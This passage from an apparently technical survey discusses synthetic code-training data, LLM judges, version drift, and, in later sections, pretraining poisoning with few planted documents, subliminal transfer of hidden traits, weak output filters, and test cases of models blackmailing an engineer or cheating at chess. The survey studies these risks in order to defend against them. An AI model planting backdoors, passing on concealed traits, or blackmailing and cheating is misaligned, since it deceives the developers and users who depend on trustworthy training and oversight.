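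Questions about reasons and advice are common enough to matter. *Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning* (2026) examined 9,611 items about frameworks that train one model on data held in many separate places. "Why" questions made up 44% of the items from GitHub and 14% of those from Stack Overflow. Many of these ask why a program misbehaves, which a developer can often find out by running it, so the share that no tool can settle is smaller. *Energy-Efficient Software Development* (2024) sampled 278 Stack Overflow posts, of which 12% asked for best practice or help with a decision. Both subjects are narrow, so these figures are only a rough guide.

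Manuals don't help much with questions whose answers tools can't check. Maalej and Robillard (2013) found in *Patterns of Knowledge in API Reference Documentation* that the reference manuals of Java and Microsoft's .NET covered functions and structure well but rarely explained concepts or the reasons for a design. A model that answers a "why" question therefore usually has no passage to copy from and no tool to check its answer.

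### Keeping or dropping the unchecked answers

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 pairs and a tool can check 700 of them. In both the checkable and uncheckable groups, 60% of the answers are right. If the check keeps 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, 378 right and 28 wrong pairs remain from the 700. If the developer also keeps the other 300, those add 120 wrong pairs, and the share of wrong pairs in the corpus rises from 7% to 21%. More than four fifths of the wrong pairs are then unchecked.

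Developers have accepted the risk of keeping wrong answers. Shaw and colleagues kept STILTS plotting commands because they looked convincing, and IBM kept the answers to CodeAlchemy's developer tasks without running them. Errors in such answers are hard to find later, because a fluent but wrong explanation of a design looks just like a correct one.

If the developer drops the 300 answers, the corpus is cleaner but contains no answers about reasons or choices. A model trained on it would learn what each function returns and very little about when to use it. The developer probably wouldn't notice, because tests such as HumanEval and MBPP run code and don't evaluate explanations. If the new model also writes the next batch, the gap widens, because that model was trained on fewer answers about reasons or choices.

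### How well model judges check code

The usual substitute for a tool is a model judge, a language model that grades each answer. Until recently, judges did this poorly, even for code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a written requirement and a short program, and asked whether the program met the requirement, without letting them run anything. By Farrag's averages of the results, the models rejected 41.9% of the correct programs, and 60.7% when they also had to explain each rejection and propose a fix.

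Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and found that part of the problem lay in the test data. The code meant to verify the MBPP programs defined its tests but never called them, so it had passed 252 programs with known bugs. Running a few deliberately broken programs through that check would have exposed the fault. Better tests and a closer reading of the requirements then showed that 79 of the 424 programs still listed as correct were defective, and that many of the judgments counted as mistakes were right.

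With corrected labels, the judges accepted 1.0% of wrong programs and rejected 3.7% of right ones, or 5.9% if they also had to give an explanation and a fix. Putting the 1.0% and 3.7% rates into the purity formula (f = 0.01, t = 0.963) gives 96% purity even when only 20% of the generator's answers are right, compared with 69% for the check with f = 0.1. By these figures, a current judge is a stronger check than many sets of unit tests.

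The figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that at least one judge had rejected. A faulty program that every judge accepted would still count as correct. The bugs were also mostly planted in short programs, and a good generator's own mistakes are likely to be subtler. Before the last corrections to the labels, the share of correct programs that a judge rejected ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that verdicts on code depend on the model, the format of the task and the wording of the prompt.

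Letting a judge rewrite the answers it rejects would be risky. Its fixes for buggy programs passed the tests 93% of the time, but 35 of its 121 fixes for correct programs it had rejected failed the tests or didn't run. Showing the judges the results of running the examples in the requirement made no clear difference once Farrag had corrected the labels.

### Why judges are weaker where they are needed most

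A sandbox could have checked all of those programs. A judge's accuracy on them doesn't carry over to reasons and advice, which have no correct labels to measure it against. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) compared judges with human experts and found the judges more reliable when an error was explicit and visible on the surface of the text. An invented reason for a missing timeout has no such visible sign.

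Judges also favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. All eight models had the bias, and on average a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. The quality of the answer can't explain this, because they were all ranking the same text. The questions were medical, so the size of the effect for software is unknown.

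Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the apparent self-preference measured in earlier studies was uncertainty. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and compared how often it voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o, and some of the tasks involved programming.

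The loop still has a problem, because a judge that can't answer a question may accept a wrong answer whoever wrote it, so swapping in another judge of the same ability won't help much. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that harmful self-preference persists mainly where the judge does badly on the task itself. Questions about a library released last month are such a case. In that study, longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that reasoning helps once they had allowed for uncertainty.

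A panel of different judges is only a partial remedy because the judges tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate weaker models because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same one. The effect was strongest between models from the same company or family. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same overlap between language models and specialised decision models from different vendors, so combining the two gained little. As a rough estimate from the formula for overlapping unit tests, five judges would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones if c were 0.5.

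A judge may also shift the corpus towards text that models wrote. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that all its judges underrated the correctness of code written by people, but this wasn't true of code written by models. A judge choosing between a plain sentence from the manual and a model's smoother version may choose the model's.

### A judge inside pretraining

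The loop normally uses a judge as a filter before training. Meta's Self-Improving Pretraining uses one during training instead. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*:

1. Cut a document from the corpus into a beginning and the 128 tokens that follow it.
2. Have the model that is in training write 16 continuations of the beginning.
3. Have a strong, fully trained model score each one. For factual accuracy it compares the continuation with the original text and gives 1 for no invented statements, 0.5 for possible ones and 0 for definite ones. It adds a separate score for general quality.
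4. Adjust the model to make high-scoring continuations more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The factual accuracy experiment continued pretraining a Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The Llama model's average score on factual tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, while ordinary continued pretraining on the same corpus raised it to 44.0.

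The same gpt-oss-120b also graded five of the seven tests in that average, so the trained model may partly have learned to give answers that this judge accepts. The other two were multiple-choice tests from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and needed no judge. Scores on those two rose from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5. These are real gains, but much smaller than the rise of almost 35 points on one of the judge-graded tests.

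In separate experiments on safety, Tan and colleagues trained a model to rewrite harmful passages. Pretraining a new model on the rewritten text raised its safety score from 85.2 to 96.7 but hardly improved its writing. They did not use the rewriter in the factual accuracy experiment, so they did not test whether rewriting makes a corpus more accurate. When they trained a model on its own continuations without a judge, its output turned into meaningless strings and its quality score fell from 50 to 2.0. This fits Ng's argument that a model gains nothing from its own direct responses.

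The judge in the factual experiment compared answers with a passage from the corpus. A manual page could serve the same purpose for questions it answers, but most questions about reasons or advice have no such passage. The method also leaves developers with a better model but no text, so a later model can't learn from the judge's verdicts unless developers repeat the process.

### Answers that expire

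A checked answer can also become wrong later, for instance when a library changes. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models handle such changes with 328 Python problems, each tied to a particular version of one of 26 libraries. Every problem involves a documented change that broke older code, and hidden tests run each solution with that version installed. One problem requires a chart made with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn and a bandwidth of 1.5. GPT-4o mini wrote `bw=1.5`, the older form, and failed because this version expects `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

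Most of the versions came out early enough for the models to have seen them in training. The difficulty was therefore in choosing between several versions that the model had already read about. The best models solved 48–51% of the problems unaided. These were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Help at the time of use made a clear difference. This is how GPT-4.1 did:

| Help given to GPT-4.1 | Problems solved |
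|---|---|
| None | 48.5% |
| The three most relevant documents that a search found | 58.5% |
| The error from one visible test, and a second attempt | 63.4% |

The search found only about half of the documents that the problems needed, so a better search might have closed the gap. The second attempt also had an unfair advantage, since the visible test resembled the hidden ones.

A loop that doesn't record versions would create the same confusion in its own corpus. A pair with bw=1.5 could pass in a sandbox with an older seaborn, and a pair with bw_adjust=1.5 could pass in one with version 0.13.0. Both would be right, but a model trained on them without version numbers couldn't tell when each applies. The question should include the version, because the model trains only on the text, not on the developer's database. The check should also record warnings, since libraries often keep an outdated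 parameter working for a while but print a warning when it is used.

If the developer saves the code and its tests, a program can rerun every pair when a new version of a library comes out, and the developer can leave out or relabel the failing pairs in the next corpus. Unchecked answers can't be updated this way. For example, advice to avoid the requests library because it lacks some feature becomes wrong once its maintainers add that feature, and no test will detect the error.

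### When the manual and the software disagree

A failed check can mean that the documentation is wrong, rather than that the generator made a mistake. The startsWithAny method in Java's commons-lang library checks whether a text begins with any of several given strings. Its documentation described the comparison as case-insensitive, so that "HELLO World!" would match "hell", but the code was case-sensitive. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, use this example and report that GPT-4.1 mini usually failed to detect the inconsistency when they asked it directly. The comparison happens several layers down in the code, but running a test reveals the mismatch immediately.

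Conflicts between documentation and code are common. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,991 functions from 20 open-source projects in four programming languages. In at least 11% of them, the documentation contradicted the code or described something the code didn't do. Some of the functions were internal ones that a published manual might leave out, so the rate for manuals may differ. GPT-4.1, used as a plain judge, flagged 82–91% of the functions, too many to be useful for finding the conflicts. It often flagged functions because the documentation didn't mention some detail of the code.

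These conflicts affect the tests as well. Zhao and colleagues' results favoured writing tests from a description of what the code should do, but tests written from a faulty manual will fail a correct answer. CASCADE helps to distinguish conflicts from faulty tests. A model writes tests from the documentation, and CASCADE runs them on the real code. If a test fails, a model writes a new implementation from the same documentation. CASCADE reports a conflict only if the new implementation passes that test. Otherwise the test is probably wrong. When Kiecker and colleagues ran CASCADE on other projects, it found 13 previously unknown conflicts, and the developers have since fixed ten.

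When a tool's result conflicts with the documentation, the check can't show which is wrong. Xu and colleagues describe a function that is documented as returning the highest position in a list plus one but returns the highest position. The pair should give the observed result, because that is the useful answer for a programmer who uses the current version. It should also include the manual's wording, the version and a note that the manual and the result conflict. In the commons-lang case, the developers corrected one word in the manual, and the observed result stayed right. If they had changed the code instead, a pair without the note would have wrongly contradicted the manual.

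### Five ways to handle unchecked answers

Discarding answers that no tool can check takes the least work, and developers have tested this option most, since every pipeline with a strict tool check does it. The tests show that the remaining pairs teach a model to write working code, but they don't measure what the model loses in explanation and judgement.

Fedora's developers keep an answer only if it comes with a quotation from its source. This rule would have caught the half of the wrong statements studied by Kou and colleagues that had no source. It would probably also have removed most of those that misread a correct post, because the quotation would have replaced the misreading. It would have let through the few that copied an error from a post, and the commons-lang manual's claim about upper and lower case. The rule also excludes every question that the page alone can't answer. Nobody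 has compared a model trained under this rule with one trained without it.

A developer could instead keep everything and label each pair by the strength of its check, for example "passed tests in version 2.32", "quoted from the manual" or "accepted by a model judge only". Later developers could then apply a stricter standard without regenerating the data. If the labels are part of the training text, the model may also learn to treat a tested result differently from an opinion, but it may instead learn to write "passed tests" under answers that nobody has tested. This option requires little beyond careful record-keeping, but it is the least tested of the five, because no experiment described here compared a model trained with such labels to one trained without them.

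People can review a random sample of the pairs. If they find no errors in n pairs, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean pairs put it below 1%. At five minutes a pair, that takes 25 hours. Zhang and colleagues used a small review of this kind to evaluate PriCoder's judge. Review works best with a separate sample for each kind of question, because a low overall error rate can hide a high one among answers that give advice. But reviewing a sample only measures errors and doesn't correct the rest of the data. The people able to review an answer about a design decision are also often the library's own developers, and the loop was meant to make up for a shortage of such people.

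The last option is to leave these questions out of training and give the model the relevant documents when someone asks. This avoids storing an opinion that will become outdated, and GPT-4.1's gain of ten points on GitChameleon shows that it can work. But in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models correct facts they lacked for questions about Wikipedia facts, library code and maths, and the gains were small. Some models did worse than with no help, especially when the prompt contained more facts. Sometimes the model ignored the new fact, and sometimes it used the fact but reasoned badly. The largest model they tested was probably OpenAI's o4-mini, so newer models may do better. For reasons and advice, retrieval also has an advantage over training, because the model can show the user a discussion with its date and objections intact, if someone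 has written one.

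## Planted text and inherited traits that pass the checks

Suppose a documentation page recommends fetching web pages with `requests.get(url, verify=False)`, which turns off the library's check that a site is genuine. A generator given this page writes a pair whose code uses the option. The code fetches the right page and passes its unit test, so the pair joins the corpus, and later models trained on it learn to use the unsafe option.

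The check worked correctly, but passing it doesn't show who wrote the seed document, what they wanted, or what else a model will learn from the pair. Whoever wrote this page may have been careless, but someone who wants to influence future models could write such a page on purpose. A generator can also transfer its own habits, which nobody planted.

### How many planted documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models to find out how many planted documents would implant a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after a certain phrase. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They trained the others, all from the two smallest sizes, on half or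 twice as many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each corpus and trained every combination three times.

The behaviour took hold in models of every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models much harder to influence than small ones. More training on clean text slowly weakened a similar planted behaviour, at speeds that the study's researchers couldn't yet explain.

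More complicated behaviours may need more planted text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters that learn to operate a computer's command line. A behaviour planted during pretraining survived all the later, clean stages of training. The planted text made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but 0.1% of a corpus the size of Llama 3's would be 15 billion tokens.

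Strangers can often add text to documentation. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that many websites routinely accept outside content, and it traces such text through crawling, extraction and filtering. The loop then multiplies whatever gets through. If a generator writes 20 pairs from each page, 13 planted pages become 260 pairs. It is unclear whether those pairs would work like Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, which all used the same phrase, because a generator might not copy the planted phrase. A strict grounding rule makes copying more likely because each answer has to quote its page.

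### Whether planted text survives the writing step

Planted text can also enter the loop through the generator's own training. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data that was 2% planted, with content such as a false mathematical fact or a biased recommendation. They then used the model to produce synthetic data by answering ordinary questions. At most about 1% of the answers contained the planted content, and usually far fewer did. The main reason seems to be that ordinary questions rarely touch the planted topic. In the four cases they examined, at most 0.24% of the questions in large public collections did.

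The result is reassuring about a generator that writes from clean manuals. It is much weaker evidence about planted manuals, because whoever plants a page also chooses its topic, and the developer's system makes the generator cover every page.

Liang and colleagues then designed planted text specifically to spread. In most of their tests, the planted text appeared in more than half of the synthetic answers, and in one case in 88%. Models trained on those answers picked up the planted behaviour about as strongly as the first model had. A filter that looked for sudden changes in how predictable the text was caught 87% of crude planted text but only 29% of a well-disguised version, and it flagged 14% of clean examples.

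### Subliminal learning

A model can also pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025, called it subliminal learning, and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Instruct a model to love cats. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
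3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers that it loves cats, although it trained only on numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues got the same effect with code and with written-out reasoning. Testing such code by running it would not remove the trait, because the trait doesn't depend on the code being wrong.

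The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, and mostly vanished when they didn't, for example when a GPT-4.1 model taught a Qwen model. Some mathematics by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain this, and a simplified version goes as follows. Let Δ be the small change in the teacher's parameters that gave it the trait, and let J be a table of how much each output moves when each parameter moves. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. If the student starts from the same parameters and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that change and the teacher's is proportional to

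Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

This is a square, so it can't be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. The argument doesn't work if the student has different starting parameters, because that student has a different J.

Later work has found more serious traits that pass in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher cheated at a computer chess game, and students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none of the others. The training data in both experiments included the teacher's probabilities for each token, which a text corpus doesn't contain. Training on text alone still passed on the French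 habit, but it took 50 times as many examples and the rate reached 17% at best.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standard opening instructions as in training, and in 12.9% without them, against 8.9% before training. They found no effect when they trained all the parameters, as pretraining does, instead of a small add-on (a method called LoRA). That would lower the risk for the loop, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer with full fine-tuning in a model of 160 million parameters. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found Qwen the most affected of three models and Ministral largely insensitive.

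### When the next model starts from fresh weights

A developer whose models write training data for their successors, as Alibaba's Qwen models have done, may come close to meeting the shared-base condition, because the successor often has a similar design and is trained on much of the same corpus. The condition holds exactly if the developer continues pretraining the model from which the generator was derived, but a new pretraining run starts from new random parameters.

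Tang and colleagues tested which of these shared features matter. Using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, they fine-tuned students on number lists from teachers that preferred a certain animal. They counted a run as successful if the student favoured the animal more strongly than every comparison student trained on a neutral model's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs |
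|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer occurred more often than chance would explain in every row, so shared weights aren't necessary, but they make a very large difference. A successor model resembles the lower rows, where the typical rise was less than a tenth of that for the same model. The gap was smaller within the OLMo family, where the rise was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models with different starting weights and a different corpus.

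Even the lower rows may not apply to a new pretraining run, because every student had already been pretrained and was then trained only on the numbers. Tang and colleagues also tested students taken from different points in pretraining. Early ones learned little from any teacher, and the effect rose sharply only later. A new model might therefore pick up few traits from synthetic text used near the start of pretraining, and more from text added near the end or in continued pretraining.

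Vo and colleagues taught a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on lists of numbers it generated. They continued for ten generations, with each student teaching the next and every student starting from the same original model. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The trait faded, unlike the errors in the earlier calculation, which build up because each round adds new ones. A typical chain may lose the trait faster, because the researchers picked two of their three chains for having teachers that produced many usable lists.

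### Ordinary text carries more than numbers

The loop produces both sentences and code, and hidden traits seem to pass between model families more easily through sentences. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemma model a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan, had it answer general requests, and removed every visible reference to the preference from its answers. A Qwen model trained on those answers named Reagan in 96% of its replies to questions about favourites, and a Llama model named him in 74%. Models trained on normal answers never named him.

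With 5,000 very open-ended requests, the student named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open ones. A generator's own traits can affect its advice on choosing a library, but they have almost no effect on its answer to what round(2.5) returns. Questions that no tool can check therefore probably carry the most hidden influence. Unlike in Souly and colleagues' result, the effect depended on the share of such examples in the training data rather than their number, so mixing in other text should weaken it.

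Rewriting documents faithfully doesn't prevent a model's traits from transferring either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on paraphrases from a teacher model with a preference for dolphins raised the student's preference for them by 19.1 points. The increase was 18.1 points even when the text contradicted the preference. The teacher and student were the same model.

A model judge may pass on its traits without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, each scored once by a judge, and still picked up the judge's hidden trait. A filter that only keeps or drops pairs gives a student less information than a score does, so the risk in the loop may be smaller.

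### Documents that teach intended values

Model-written text can also improve the behavior of models trained on it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had models write stories in which an AI behaves admirably, along with documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave and why. They then trained a model on this text in the style of pretraining. In a fictional dilemma where the model could blackmail an engineer, the training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate test, the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

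In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant in similar dilemmas. A judge had confirmed that the assistant behaved well in every example, but the training cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed good reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets had passed the same check on the assistant's behaviour, so the difference came from the rest of the text.

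Models also recalled the constitution better, and invented less, after training on documents than on the same content as chats. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that chats about unfamiliar facts teach an assistant to make things up. If so, a developer might do better to put some checked answers into the corpus as tutorials or reference pages. The tests covered a limited set of scenarios on Anthropic's own models, and the researchers don't fully understand why documents work better.

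### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is a record of where each pair came from. A developer can store the seed document's address and version, the generator, the prompt and the check, along with any label for how strong the check is. If someone later discovers a planted page, the developer can remove every pair that came from it before the next pretraining run. The record doesn't repair a model that has already trained on those pairs, and it doesn't identify which pairs are harmful. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), on synthetic speech, treats such records as necessary but not sufficient for tracing a model's behaviour back to its data. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) selected generated financial text by its source over three rounds of retraining, and concluded that identifying where text came from and judging whether it makes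 good training data are separate problems.

Using a generator from another model family should reduce subliminal transfer, but the evidence is mixed. Dubiński and colleagues improved a Qwen model's letter counting by training it on unrelated text from a better-counting Qwen teacher, while a Nemotron model learned nothing from such text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. Those teachers' signals were faint and mostly in numbers, whereas the preferences that Draganov and colleagues studied transferred easily between families through ordinary text. Changing the generator also doesn't protect against planted pages, which any model would read.

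Developers can guard against planted pages by screening the seed documents, which is much less work than screening the output because one page can yield hundreds of times its own length in synthetic text. They could take manuals from a project's own repository at a fixed release, leave out reader comments, scan the code for unsafe options such as verify=False, and limit the number of pairs per page. None of the studies here tested these steps in a documentation pipeline. Filtering the output for hidden traits has worked poorly in tests. Draganov and colleagues gave a judge a full description of how they had made their data, and it flagged less than 6% of the examples. Having another model paraphrase every answer weakened the hidden preference but didn't reliably remove it.

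Audits of the trained model caught some of what the filters missed. When Draganov and colleagues questioned their models directly, a judge noticed something odd in every test of the models with an unconditional preference, but also in 30% of tests of a normal model. The audits did much worse when the preference appeared only after certain words. After Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions, their tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but measurements of the models' internal activity still showed the trait. Those measurements relied on knowing the original teachers, which an auditor normally wouldn't. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests also auditing the generator, which makes sense for the loop because a developer can do it before the generator writes anything.
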